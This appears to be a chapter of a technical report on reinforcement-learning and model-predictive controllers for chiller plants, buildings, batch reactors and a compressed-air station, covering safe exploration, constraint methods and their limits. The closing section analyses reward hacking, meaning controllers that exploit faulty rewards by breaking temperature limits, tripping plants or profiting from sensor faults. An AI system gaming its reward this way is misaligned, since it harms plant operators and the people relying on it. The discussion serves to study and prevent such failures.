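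The trials also measured the energy use of the whole chiller plant, which avoids a common source of error. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, researchers controlled only part of a building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from neighbouring rooms.

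Khabbazi and Kircher simulated a building in which an advanced controller heated one quarter of the floor area for five days. That quarter cost $8.34 to heat instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of 18 per cent. But the quarter was cooler than before and drew heat from the rest of the building, where heating costs rose by $1.21. The building as a whole saved 62 cents, or about 1.5 per cent of its total heating cost.

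BCOOLER ran the plant that supplied the buildings, so it could not increase its reward by shifting work to another chiller plant next door. But the reward left out the energy used by the fans that blow air over the cold pipes inside the buildings. Warmer supply water reduces the chillers' work but may make those fans run harder. The temperature limits restricted this effect, but the reported savings do not account for any extra fan energy.

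### Drifting sensors and ageing equipment

The plants changed while BCOOLER was learning. Minerals, dirt and biological growth build up inside chillers over months or years and reduce their efficiency, which cleaning suddenly restores. Temperature sensors drift, and recalibration makes their readings jump. Engineers also changed the software that passed BCOOLER's commands to the equipment several times during the trials.

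BCOOLER learned to compensate for one such error. A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced water that measured 43 °F in the pipe, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F instead, which brought the water in the pipe to its limit of 45 °F and saved energy.

The correction works only while the error stays the same. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F, two degrees over the limit. Daily retraining would correct this only gradually, because after 30 days of operation one new day makes up about 3 per cent of the data, if every sample counts equally. Dropping old data sooner would help, but would leave fewer examples of unusual weather. If the sensor on the shared pipe drifted instead, BCOOLER would hold the water at the wrong temperature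 and every check would still pass.

These changes are also why Luo and colleagues report no ablations (tests with one part of the system removed). A fair comparison of two versions required running both for long enough in similar weather, and the trials were too short. We therefore know that the whole system saved energy, but not how much the exploration, the submodels or the choice of training data contributed. The team also did not compare the system live with MPC or a simpler optimiser, which might have found the same balance between towers and chillers.

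### A few hours of exploration, then MPC

An earlier experiment at Google did test the value of exploration separately. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller for the air-cooling units on a large server floor. The researchers first moved the controls at random for a few hours to learn a model, then used it for model-predictive control (MPC).

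During exploration, each fan speed and valve opening moved up or down by a random amount every 30 seconds. The engineers limited the size of each move and kept every control within a range that past operation suggested was safe. The linear model predicted temperatures and air pressures from the last five nearby readings and control settings, the servers' power use, and the incoming water's temperature.

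Lazic and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three datasets and let each version control the floor for about a day. They calculated a cost from fan power and water use, using only periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Training data | Share of readings near target | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 85.8% | 110.2 |
| 1 week of PID logs | 77.2% | 117.9 |
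| 3 hours of control without exploration | 87.9% | 140.4 |

The week of logs contained 56 times as much data as the exploration but produced a worse controller. The PID loops had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water. A model could predict the air temperature from that relationship without learning what the fans and valves did, like the model that ignored the pumps.

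In the third test, the controller chose the settings its current model predicted to be best from the start. It used a wider range of settings than the PID loops but never chose one to gain information, and its final model was the most expensive to use. The three models ranked in the same order by cost at high and low server loads and with warmer and cooler water. However, each was tested for only one day, and the first two cost almost the same over all readings, including those far from target.

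Lazic and colleagues also compared the exploration-trained controller with the existing PID loops. With the same temperature targets, the controller cut the dollar cost by 6 per cent. When it controlled the temperature beside the servers directly, it cut the cost by about 9 per cent. The PID loops were still cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded.

A few hours were enough partly because the model was simple. The floor also had dozens of similar cooling units in a regular layout, so the engineers could use one set of parameters for many places, and each unit's random moves added information about all of them. Three hours at 30-second steps gives 360 steps, whereas BCOOLER would have had 36 in the same time, from a single plant whose load changed with the number of people in the buildings.

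Exploring once, at the beginning, also makes supervision easier, because engineers can choose a quiet period and watch. But the initial data cover only the conditions of those few hours. Lazic and colleagues kept updating the model when its predictions were clearly wrong, and they note that rare conditions or gradual changes might require further exploration. BCOOLER explored a little every day, so it continued to collect data as conditions changed, but it sometimes chose a worse action as a result.

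### Later trials in a house and a hotel

Learning in occupied buildings is still rare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, cites an earlier finding that only 11 per cent of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in a real building.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that learned for a month in an occupied house in Indiana in January and February 2025. Every hour, it used a simple thermal model of the house to choose the thermostat setpoint for a heat pump. After the first day, it updated the model and its own cost weights every midnight. The researchers compared it with a model predictive controller they had tested in the same house two winters earlier.

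The learning controller started from a month of records in which the thermostat setpoint had hardly changed, and it did not explore. Some of what it learned was physically wrong, including a negative estimate of how much sunlight warms the house, which would mean that sunshine cools it. Mulayim and colleagues blame the lack of varied data. They also note that the controller planned heating power but could only set a temperature, so the heat pump often ran differently from the plan.

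It still used 20.9 per cent less energy than ordinary thermostat control, after adjustment for the weather (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3 per cent). MPC used 18.1 per cent less (4.4 to 30.9 per cent), so the test does not show which was better.

Much of the saving came from keeping the house colder. The average indoor temperature was 18.3 °C with the learning controller, 19.1 °C with MPC and 19.9 °C with the ordinary thermostat. Adjusted for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the savings fell to 8.0 per cent for learning and 11.3 per cent for MPC. The occupants reported discomfort three times during the month of learning, first on the second day. But Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up the learning controller in another house would take about six days, compared with nine for MPC.

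A newer system, in a hotel, is designed to learn every night from the building's own data. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) first trained a controller for the hotel's cooling valves in a simulator built from past records. At a second hotel, this method had the same problem as BCOOLER's early model. For 26 of 45 cooling units, energy use fell in the simulator as the valve opened but rose in the raw data. Ali and colleagues therefore designed a second version that learns directly from recorded operation and keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

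Since September 2026, the first version has run on 104 units in shadow mode, where the system logs its commands but does not carry them out. The second version has also run only in shadow mode. This lets engineers check the commands without risk, but the old controller still runs the building, so the new data do not include the effects of the learned policy's commands. Ali and colleagues say that only an active trial can show whether the policy performs better. They estimate that it would take about four weeks to measure a 10 per cent saving to within half its value, at 68 per cent confidence, and about four months for a 5 per cent saving.

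## Batch reactors: exploring when every trial is a whole batch

A learning controller in a chiller plant makes 288 decisions a day, and a poor decision usually wastes only some electricity. Makers of drugs, speciality chemicals and many foods work in batches instead. They fill a reactor, take it through a planned course of temperatures and feeds, empty it and start again. A bad decision at any point can spoil everything in the reactor, so trying a new recipe puts a full batch at risk.

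Manufacturers also learn a batch's quality late, usually only from laboratory tests after it ends, as Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*. In their simulated reactor, a batch lasts an hour and has 40 control steps, and a poor laboratory result does not show which of the 40 cooling decisions caused it. A training run of 35,000 steps, like those on the Industrial Benchmark, would take 875 such batches.

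### When a trial pays

Suppose a manufacturer plans a campaign of 200 batches and uses the first 20 for trials. The trials find a recipe worth an extra $1,000 a batch, so the other 180 batches gain $180,000. Each trial may also produce a batch that the manufacturer has to scrap, at a cost of $100,000. If the risk is 5 per cent per trial, the trials spoil one batch on average and the campaign has a net gain of $80,000. At 15 per cent, they spoil three on average, which costs $300,000, and the campaign has a net loss of $120,000.

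On average, trials pay if the scrap risk p satisfies

p < (N − n) g / (n L)

where N is the number of batches in the campaign, n the number of trials, g the gain per later batch and L the cost of a scrapped batch. Here the break-even risk is 180,000 / 2,000,000, or 9 per cent.

This break-even risk depends heavily on the length of the campaign. For the same 20 trials, it would be 49 per cent with 1,000 batches and 1 per cent with 40. These figures hold only if the trials are certain to find the improvement. If they have only an even chance, the break-even risk in the 200-batch campaign falls to 4.5 per cent.

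If the manufacturer tries only milder changes, with a scrap risk of 1 per cent, the trials cost $20,000 on average instead of $100,000. This campaign is more profitable than the riskier one if the milder changes yield an improvement of more than about $560 a batch.

The outcome can also differ considerably from the average. At a 5 per cent risk, the trials have about a one in four chance of spoiling two or more batches, in which case the campaign loses money. A large company can accept that because it runs many campaigns, and gains in some offset losses in others.

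That reasoning fails when a trial could injure someone. Suppose a trial has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an explosion, and an accountant puts the cost at $50 million. The expected cost is $5,000 a trial, the same as for a 5 per cent risk of losing a $100,000 batch, so both trials are acceptable under the formula. But the operators beside the reactor bear the risk while the company receives the gain, and no number of good batches makes up for a death. Running 20 trials would not confirm the estimate either, because even if the true chance were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 98 per cent chance of seeing no explosion.

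Engineers therefore have to rule out such trials whatever their expected gain, and keep interlocks and relief systems that work independently of the learning controller. The controller can then explore among the remaining trials, where the worst likely result is a lost batch.

### Limits with an adjustable price

To keep a limit separate from the reward, engineers can write the task as a constrained Markov decision process:

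maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return of the policy π. J_C is the expected total of a separate cost, such as the number of degrees above a temperature limit, and d is the maximum allowed value of J_C.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, distinguish limits on a total or an average from limits that must hold at every step. If the allowance is 10 degrees in total, a reactor passes whether it runs 1 degree too hot for ten steps or 10 degrees too hot for one. Close to a runaway reaction, that difference could determine whether the runaway happens, so a temperature limit meant to prevent it has to apply at every step.

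The most common way to train under a constraint is to give violations a price, called a Lagrange multiplier (λ), and adjust it during training. The network maximises

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

and after each round the algorithm updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises when violations exceed the allowance and falls when they are below it, so engineers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance (for fixed penalties, see "Reward failures: a cooled reactor and a compressed-air station").

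But the price rises only after breaches have happened. Suppose a network learns in rounds of ten batches, and each breach of the temperature limit adds $2,000 to the value of the yield. The engineers allow an average of 0.1 breaches per batch and start the price λ at zero. In the first round, the network breaches the limit four times, or 0.4 times per batch. With η = $1,000, the price rises by 1,000 × (0.4 − 0.1) = $300. Breaching the limit is still profitable, so the network continues at the same rate. The price passes $2,000 only after seven rounds, and by then the reactor has breached the limit 28 times in 70 batches.

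The breaches then stop, but the price falls by $100 in each clean round. After two clean rounds it is down to $1,900, and the network starts breaking the limit again. In the long run the breaches average the permitted 0.1 a batch, but they come in bursts of four. A larger η would end the first series of breaches sooner but cause bigger swings afterwards.

Su and colleagues list the same weaknesses: the method does not guarantee that a policy obeys its limits, its multipliers need careful tuning, and the policy may oscillate around the boundary. At best, it finds a policy that meets the limits on average once training is complete. It therefore suits training in a simulator or on recorded data, as in the *DeepThermal* system for power stations. Dogru (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Process Control Under Sensory Uncertainty*, used a Lagrangian method for a tank system and reported that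 it gave smooth transitions between states and sped up offline training.

### Chance constraints in a simulated algae reactor

A chance constraint limits how often a batch may go wrong:

P(every limit holds throughout the batch) ≥ 1 − α

Setting a probability that a batch meets all its limits is stricter than setting the same probability for each limit separately. If a process has three limits and each holds in 99 per cent of batches, up to 3 per cent of batches may break at least one.

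In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to stay within all three of its limits in 99.9 per cent of batches. They split the permitted failure rate of 0.1 per cent equally among the limits, so the policy could break each one in about one batch in 3,000.

They modelled the process with Gaussian processes, which give each prediction as a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is larger where there are few data. The policy then has to stay far enough from each limit to allow for the uncertainty:

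mean + ξ √((1 − ι) / ι) × standard deviation ≤ limit

Here ι (iota) is the permitted probability of breaking this limit, and ξ (xi) is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the margin. When ξ = 1, the rule works for any distribution with the stated mean and standard deviation.

That generality requires a very large margin. For a probability of 1 in 3,000, the square root gives a margin of 55 standard deviations, whereas normally distributed errors would need only 3.4. If a predicted temperature has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, these margins are 27 °C and 1.7 °C. BCOOLER, the chiller controller, used a margin of one standard deviation.

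Mowbray and colleagues therefore searched for smaller values of ξ. They trained a separate policy for each set of values, ran each policy many times on the Gaussian-process model, and compared the policies on productivity and on how often they stayed within the limits. Once ξ is below 1, the inequality no longer guarantees the 99.9 per cent, so the evidence for the smaller margin comes from these runs on the model.

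During training, they also changed the reward. In simplified form it was

r′ = r − ζ × variance − κ × (excess over the tightened limit)

where ζ (zeta) and κ (kappa) set the weights. The variance term keeps the policy in regions that the data describe well, like the uncertainty penalty in "A simulated vinyl acetate plant: replacing plant data with a model".

The test process was a simulation of microalgae that produce lutein, a yellow pigment. Once a day for six days, the controller set the light intensity and the inflow of nitrate, a nutrient. The limits applied to the amount of biomass, the nitrate remaining for the cells, and the ratio of lutein to biomass. The researchers simulated 32 batches with widely varied settings, fitted the Gaussian processes to them, and used PPO to train the policy on the fitted Gaussian processes. They then tested the policy on 500 batches simulated with the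 original equations, whose parameters varied at random by about 5 per cent.

| Controller | Simulated batches within all limits | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with chance constraints | 100% | 15.23 |
| Fixed recipes, optimised in advance | 5–7% | 16.6–16.7 |
| Nonlinear MPC | 15% | 11.58 |

The score mainly rewards lutein at the end of the batch. The fixed recipes scored highest because they ran right at the limits, but small variations pushed nearly every batch over them. MPC also ran close to the limits and often could not find any plan that satisfied them.

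Both alternatives ignored the variation in the parameters, so the test mainly shows the value of keeping a margin. Mowbray and colleagues did not compare their policy with forms of MPC that allow for uncertainty, which also keep a margin. They also say that they cannot tell how much of the advantage came from reinforcement learning and how much from the Gaussian processes. Five hundred batches without a violation are too few to confirm a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, because at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent.

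Collecting the 32 batches of training data on a real reactor would be expensive. They outnumber the 20 trials in the 200-batch campaign and, at six days each, would occupy one reactor for over six months. The chance constraint would not protect these batches, because it applies only to the policy trained afterwards.

### Correcting an action before it reaches the reactor

A filter checks every action that the network proposes and replaces those that a model predicts will break a limit. It looks for the nearest acceptable action:

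minimise (u − u_RL)² subject to predicted outcome(s, u) ≤ limit

where u_RL is the network's proposal and u is the action sent to the equipment. This protects the process from the first trial, however little the network has learned. Su and colleagues describe two versions. A shield applies rules that engineers worked out before training. A safety layer solves a small optimisation problem at each step, usually with a linear approximation of the process.

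Suppose a reactor must stay at or below 378 kelvin, and the model predicts that the reactor's next temperature will be 380 kelvin minus 0.5 kelvin for every litre per second of cooling water. The network proposes 2 litres per second, which would give 379 kelvin. The filter raises the flow to 4 litres per second, the smallest change that brings the prediction down to 378 kelvin.

If deposits have built up in the cooling jacket, each litre per second might lower the temperature by only 0.4 kelvin. The filter would still send 4 litres per second, and the reactor would reach 378.4 kelvin. A margin of half a kelvin would have raised the flow to 5 litres per second and kept the temperature at the limit, but a larger error would need a larger margin.

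A filter that checks only one step ahead may also act too late. If the valve can deliver at most 10 litres per second, the model predicts that cooling can lower the next temperature by at most 5 kelvin. Once the predicted temperature without cooling exceeds 383 kelvin, the filter has no acceptable action left. In a reactor that heats itself, the filter must therefore also reject actions that are harmless now but lead to such a state. With an accurate model and this longer check, a filter can prevent violations throughout learning, but model-free learning was meant to avoid the need for such a model.

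Without a full model, engineers can begin with a recipe they know is safe and gradually try recipes further from it. Su and colleagues describe SafeOpt, an algorithm that does this using a Gaussian process and an assumed limit on how quickly the outcome can change. Suppose the temperature must not exceed 378 kelvin, the usual recipe peaks at 370 kelvin, and each extra kelvin of starting temperature raises the peak by at most 2 kelvin. The starting temperature can then safely rise by up to 4 kelvin. If a batch at that starting temperature peaks at 373 kelvin, 5 kelvin of margin remain, so the next batch can begin up to 2.5 kelvin warmer.

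SafeOpt also allows for measurement noise, so its steps would be smaller. Each expansion of the safe range takes at least one batch, and the method can miss a better recipe if an unsafe range separates that recipe from the starting point.

### Learning a correction to a trusted controller

Many reactors already have a controller that works acceptably. A network can learn to adjust its output instead of replacing it:

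u = u_trusted + Δu, with |Δu| ≤ δ

Before training, the correction Δu is zero and the reactor runs as it always has. The bound δ limits how far the network can move the valve. It guarantees safety only if the process can tolerate any correction up to that size, at any moment and for many steps in a row, which engineers have to establish separately.

Lin and colleagues start with a trusted controller and gradually transfer control to a network. The controller uses iterative learning control, which adjusts each batch according to the errors in the previous one. If the temperature was 2 degrees too high 20 minutes into one batch, the controller applies more cooling just before that point in the next. It also makes corrections during each batch. A Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with noisy measurements, estimates the concentrations that the laboratory will not report until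 the end of the batch.

Before it controls anything, the network learns to imitate this controller. Its reward is the negative of the difference between the two cooling flows. It then starts to share control of the reactor, with a weight θ (theta) on the trusted controller:

u = θ u_trusted + (1 − θ) u_RL

θ = (1 − exp(−1.1 |u_RL − u_trusted|)) × (K − k) / K

Here k is the number of the current batch and K is the total, 1,000. The first formula is the same as adding a correction of (1 − θ)(u_RL − u_trusted) to the trusted action. The table shows the size of that correction when the network's output is 1 or 5 litres per second more cooling than the trusted controller's, for a valve with a full range of 10 litres per second.

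| Batch | Correction when the network asks for 1 L/s more | Correction when it asks for 5 L/s more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 L/s | 0.03 L/s |
| 500 | 0.67 L/s | 2.5 L/s |
| 900 | 0.93 L/s | 4.5 L/s |
| 1,000 | 1 L/s | 5 L/s |

Protection is strong at first. No request from the network can move the flow by more than about a third of a litre per second, and extreme requests have almost no effect. But the last factor in the formula falls with every batch, whether or not the network has improved. Halfway through training, an error of 5 litres per second moves the valve by a quarter of its range, and by the end the trusted controller has no influence.

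Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated reactor in which A turns into the product B, and B then turns into an unwanted by-product. Both reactions give off heat. The cooling water was 5 degrees colder than planned, and the simulation added random disturbances. In their graphs, the method followed the planned course closely from the first shared batches, whereas PPO without guidance began badly and never caught up.

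The paper describes the online phase as "safety-guaranteed" but does not report the number of temperature violations. Any guarantee comes from the iterative controller and its linear model, and the network does not gain it by imitating that controller. The paper also does not compare the trained network with the iterative controller alone. During shared control, the network is rewarded for following the planned course and staying close to the iterative controller, so it may have learned to do no more than that controller does. Training took 1,000 batches, the equivalent of five 200-batch campaigns.

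### Leaving the limits to MPC

A trusted controller can also keep control permanently. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions* (Li and Lee, 2026), MPC chooses every action and keeps its predictions within the limits. Learning is used only to estimate what will happen after those predictions end.

MPC needs this estimate because looking far ahead takes too much computation. The controller in the study looks only three steps ahead, or 54 seconds, so it may choose a plan that looks good for a minute and causes trouble afterwards. Li and Lee add a learned estimate of the later costs:

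total cost = cost of the next three steps + γ³ (μ + κσ)

A Gaussian process estimates the later cost μ (mu) and its uncertainty σ (sigma), and γ is the discount factor. As with BCOOLER, adding the uncertainty (a positive κ) makes the controller cautious, and subtracting it (a negative κ) makes it explore. When κ = 0, the uncertainty has no effect.

The test simulated a continuous reactor, not a batch one. The controller had to keep the product's concentration at a setpoint that changed every hour, while the feed concentration drifted at random. After each round of learning, the researchers ran the new controller for 25 simulated hours and kept it only if it tracked the setpoint at least as well as the best so far. They repeated the procedure with five sets of random numbers. With κ = 3, the squared tracking error fell by 77 to 86 per cent, with an average of 80.5 per cent.

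The baseline, the same three-step MPC without any estimate of later costs, is weak because a longer horizon might have achieved part of the same improvement. With κ at 0 or −3, the error rose and fell from round to round, but Li and Lee did not discard worse controllers in those runs, so caution about uncertainty was not the only difference. In one of the five sets, κ = 0 eventually reached a lower error than κ = 3.

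The study provides less evidence about safety than about tracking, because the reactor stayed far from its limits throughout. Learning would also be harder in a batch process, because the future penalty would depend on how much of the batch remained. If the penalty included product quality, part of it would be unknown until the laboratory reported its results. Researchers can discard a worse controller in a simulator without wasting product, but in a plant the manufacturer would first have to make product with it.

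### When the model or the starting region is wrong

These methods base their margins on a model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which can also be wrong. A Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty from how similar a new state is to the recorded ones, as measured by a kernel like the one in FKDPP. If the kernel is too wide, the model underestimates its uncertainty about states unlike the recorded ones.

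Suppose the correct width is one unit and the model uses three. One unit away from the only recorded state, the model's standard deviation is then about 40 per cent of the correct one. A margin of 3.4 of the model's standard deviations is therefore only 1.4 of the correct ones. Even if the mean prediction is right, the process will break a limit about once in 12 batches instead of once in 3,000.

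More simulated data would not reveal an error in the simulator. Li and Lee state that their uncertainty measure covers the learned cost estimate, not the difference between simulator and plant. They also warn that a disturbed plant may violate limits that were applied to predictions without disturbances, at least when the controller treats those limits as soft. The algae study used the same equations to generate the training data and to simulate the "real" process, so its test included errors in the fitted model and variation in the parameters, but not a missing reaction or a faulty sensor.

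A starting region thought to be safe can be unsafe if the assumptions behind it are wrong. In the SafeOpt example, if each degree of starting temperature raised the peak by 3 kelvin instead of 2, the algorithm would class the batch that started 4 degrees warmer as safe, but that batch would peak at 382 kelvin, over the limit of 378.

The region can also become wrong when conditions change. A recipe that was safe with a clean cooling jacket may be unsafe after months of fouling, and raw material from a new supplier may react faster. Mowbray and colleagues warn that their policy would probably perform worse if a batch started in conditions that training had not covered.

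Engineers can look for such errors by comparing every batch with the model's prediction. If the model gives a 99.9 per cent range for the peak temperature and one of the first 20 batches falls outside it, the model is probably wrong, because a correct model would produce this result only about 2 per cent of the time. The safe response is to stop exploring and return to the usual recipe until someone has found the cause. Adding the batch to the training data would widen the margins near that batch's recipe but could leave the same error everywhere else.

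## Reward failures: a cooled reactor and a compressed-air station

The safety methods for batch reactors keep a process within limits that engineers have specified, but inside those limits the controller does whatever earns the most reward. If the reward is badly written, the score can rise while the plant runs worse. Researchers call the faulty formula reward misspecification and the resulting behaviour reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) attributes some cases to Goodhart's law, under which a measure that seems closely linked to the real goal can lose that link when an algorithm optimises it strongly.

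### Three faulty rewards for a reactor

The following examples are hypothetical. In each, a controller sets the temperature of a cooled reactor that should stay below 350 kelvin.

Suppose first that profit rises by 1 for every degree, and the reward subtracts λ for every degree above 350. The controller chooses the average temperature, and disturbances spread the actual temperature around it in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 kelvin. Raising the average by a degree always earns 1, but it costs λ only in the steps when the reactor is already above the limit. The gain and the cost balance when

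λ × P(T > 350) = 1

so the best policy breaks the limit in a fraction 1/λ of all steps.

| Penalty per degree (λ) | Steps above the limit | Best average temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 350.0 K |
| 10 | 10% | 347.4 K |
| 100 | 1% | 345.3 K |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 343.8 K |

With a step every 25 seconds, a penalty of ten times the profit still allows about 346 violations a day. If λ is below 1, an extra degree always adds more to the reward than it takes away, so the controller heats the reactor as far as the equipment allows.

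Steadier control does not reduce the number of violations. If better tuning halves the standard deviation to 1 kelvin, the best policy at λ = 10 raises the average to 348.7 kelvin and still breaks the limit in 10 per cent of steps, although by smaller amounts. A flat penalty for each step above the limit can be worse than a penalty per degree. With a flat penalty of 20, running at 380 kelvin instead of 350 adds 30 to the reward and subtracts only 20, so the best policy is again to heat as far as possible.

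According to *ROSARL* (2023), penalties that are too small lead to unsafe behaviour, while those that are too large may slow learning. It derives a penalty that provably makes the learned policy minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Researchers often find a value by trial instead. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) started with a penalty of 100 and kept doubling it until safety began to fall, which gave 25,600 for a simulated chemical plant. With a penalty that large, a single very unsafe run could distort the average score.

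Any reward made only of costs can also favour shutting the plant down if a run can end early. Suppose the reward is −1 at every step, for energy and materials, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Running forever is then worth −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. If a trip ends the run with a final reward of −50, the best policy is to trip the plant at once.

Raising the penalty above 100 would fix this example, but at γ = 0.999 continuing to run is worth −1,000, so the penalty would again be too small. Continuing to count costs after the trip is safer. If an idle plant loses 3 a step and takes thousands of steps to restart, tripping is worth about −300 even without a penalty. Adding a constant to the reward also changes the result here, unlike in the server rooms, where the process never ended. With 2 added to every step of operation, continuing to run is worth +100.

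A controller may trip the plant because its reward is wrong or because it is badly trained. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows the difference in a small teaching problem where falling into a pit ends the episode. With a reward of +20 for the pit, an exact calculation showed that the best policy was to head for the nearest pit, and Q-learning found that policy in all ten training runs. With a reward of +5, the best policy avoided the pits, but an undertrained agent still went into them. The paper reports that this second case was first mistaken for reward hacking. More training would help in the second case, but in the first it would only make the agent head for the pit more reliably.

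The last of the three faults comes from delay. Suppose running the reactor hot damages it, and a penalty of 1,000 arrives 500 steps later, or about three and a half hours. At γ = 0.99 that penalty counts now as

1,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 6.6

If hot operation earns an extra 0.1 at each of the 500 steps, the gains total 50 and have a discounted value of about 9.9. The controller therefore runs hot, even though this leads to a loss of 1,000.

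With γ = 0.999 the penalty would be discounted to about 606, but the controller would have to look ten times as far ahead. By the theoretical bound for finite problems, reaching the same relative accuracy would then take about ten times as many samples. If engineers know how temperature and damage are related, they can instead penalise damage as it builds up, for example through a penalty for time spent at high temperature.

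### Faulty and missing measurements

A reward with the right formula can still fail if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the temperature sensor on the reactor with λ = 10 drifts until it reads 3 degrees low. The controller keeps the average reading at 347.4 kelvin, so the true average is 350.4 kelvin. The reactor now exceeds its limit in about 59 per cent of steps, but the readings used to calculate the reward still exceed it in only 10 per cent. The score may even improve if the hotter reactor makes more product.

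Luo and colleagues found several such faults in the data from their chiller plants, besides the drift that BCOOLER learned to correct. Some sensors were stuck at one value, some jumped suddenly, and some gave physically impossible readings. Others used different units from the constants in the constraints. Automatic checks caught many of these problems, but the team found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or after the system had switched it off.

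A cost that nobody measures has no effect on the reward. Suppose that each movement of the cooling valve adds 1 cent to the product's value and causes 2 cents of wear. If the valve moves at all 3,456 steps in a day, the reward includes a gain of about $35, but the plant loses about $35 after paying for the wear. The maintenance bill may arrive months later.

A reward based on the average temperature can miss a hot spot. If four sensors in a reactor read 345 kelvin and a fifth reads 365, the average is 349, which is below the limit. A reward based on the highest reading would catch this hot spot, but not one between the sensors.

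### A compressed-air station

Many factories use compressed air to drive tools and machines, and producing it takes a lot of electricity. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a station that supplies a toolmaking factory. The station has three 30-kilowatt compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off, and about 5 cubic metres of storage in tanks and pipes.

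The researchers built a simulator from the ideal gas law and set its parameters using about two weeks of factory measurements, taken every five seconds. The network received the tank pressure, the compressors' current output and a forecast of demand up to 25 seconds ahead. It chose the setpoints, and lower-level controllers carried them out. PPO learned the task, but SAC did not learn it reliably even after some tuning.

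The reward was

R = −(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

The energy cost is the electricity used in the step multiplied by a constant price. The pressure penalty is

α × max(0, p / p_ref − 1)

where p is the tank pressure, p_ref the reference pressure and α the weight. The switching penalty protects the fixed-speed compressor, whose manufacturer limits how often it may start and stop in an hour. The simulator gives it an allowance that refills gradually, and the controller pays for switching beyond it.

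The weight α matters because energy costs are small. At an assumed price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running all three compressors at full power for five seconds costs 2.5 cents. If α were 1 and the costs were in whole currency units, a pressure 2.5 per cent above the reference would carry the same penalty. The paper does not give α, but Bezold and colleagues report that moderate changes in the weights altered the balance between energy, pressure and switching without changing the general strategy.

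As printed, this reward penalises high pressure but not low pressure, so a controller could get close to the highest possible score, zero, by switching everything off and leaving the factory without air. The trained policy instead increased output when the pressure was low, so the simulation may have included a lower limit or another penalty that the formula leaves out. Anyone who reused the published formula would have to add one.

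The discount factor was 0.995, so a cost one hour (720 steps) later counts for less than 3 per cent of its full value. The running allowance for switching largely avoids this problem, because the penalty comes as soon as the compressor exceeds the allowance. The reward does not include slow wear on the variable-speed machines.

Bezold and colleagues used three methods to examine what the policy had learned.

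- **Input tests.** They held the pressure fixed, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, and recorded the output the policy chose. Output rose with demand, in jumps where another compressor started. Four of the five pressures tested were at or above the system's upper limit of 8 bar, so these tests reveal little about low pressure.
- **Gradients.** For 800 random states, they calculated how much a small change in each input would change the policy's output. Pressure had the strongest effect, followed by the first demand forecast.
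- **SHAP values.** This method divides a decision among the inputs according to how much each one changes the output, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

To see how SHAP works, suppose a policy's average output is 40 per cent of capacity. Adding today's pressure raises it to 60, adding today's forecast instead raises it to 50, and adding both raises it to 80. Pressure contributes 20 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, an average of 25. The forecast contributes 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, an average of 15. These two averages and the starting 40 add up to 80.

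The SHAP results mostly matched the gradients, and they showed that low pressure raised output and high pressure lowered it. In one configuration, SHAP ranked a compressor's current output above the forecast, while the gradients did not. In a network trained for only five rounds, the most influential input was a compressor's current output, which suggests that these methods can help expose a policy that has not learned the task.

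They are much less useful for finding a faulty reward. A controller that ran the pressure slightly too low to save electricity would also respond mainly to pressure and demand, and would look just as plausible. None of the three methods can reveal a problem, such as wear, that is missing from both the inputs and the reward.

In a simulated replay of one representative day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4 per cent less energy than the factory's own controller. It did this by keeping the average pressure lower, and the pressure stayed below 8 bar. Bezold and colleagues leave longer comparisons and errors in the demand forecast to later work. One day without a violation is little evidence for their claim that the policy is operationally safe, especially as the policy had no hard pressure limits.

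### Simulated failures and live plants

Most documented cases of wrong rewards in building control come from simulators. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), TD3 earned a higher average reward than a rule-based controller in a simulated data centre, but apparently with more comfort violations, which the paper calls "ultimately profitable for the agent". The violations were mild, at most about 1.6 °C above the permitted range and 2.4 °C below it. As in the λ example, but in a milder form, the energy saving outweighed the penalty.

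*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a faulty sensor on a simulated four-legged robot. When the robot moved fast and hit the ground hard enough, the fault added ten times the contact force to the reward. A TD3 agent trained with the fault performed worse on the intended task than one trained without it.

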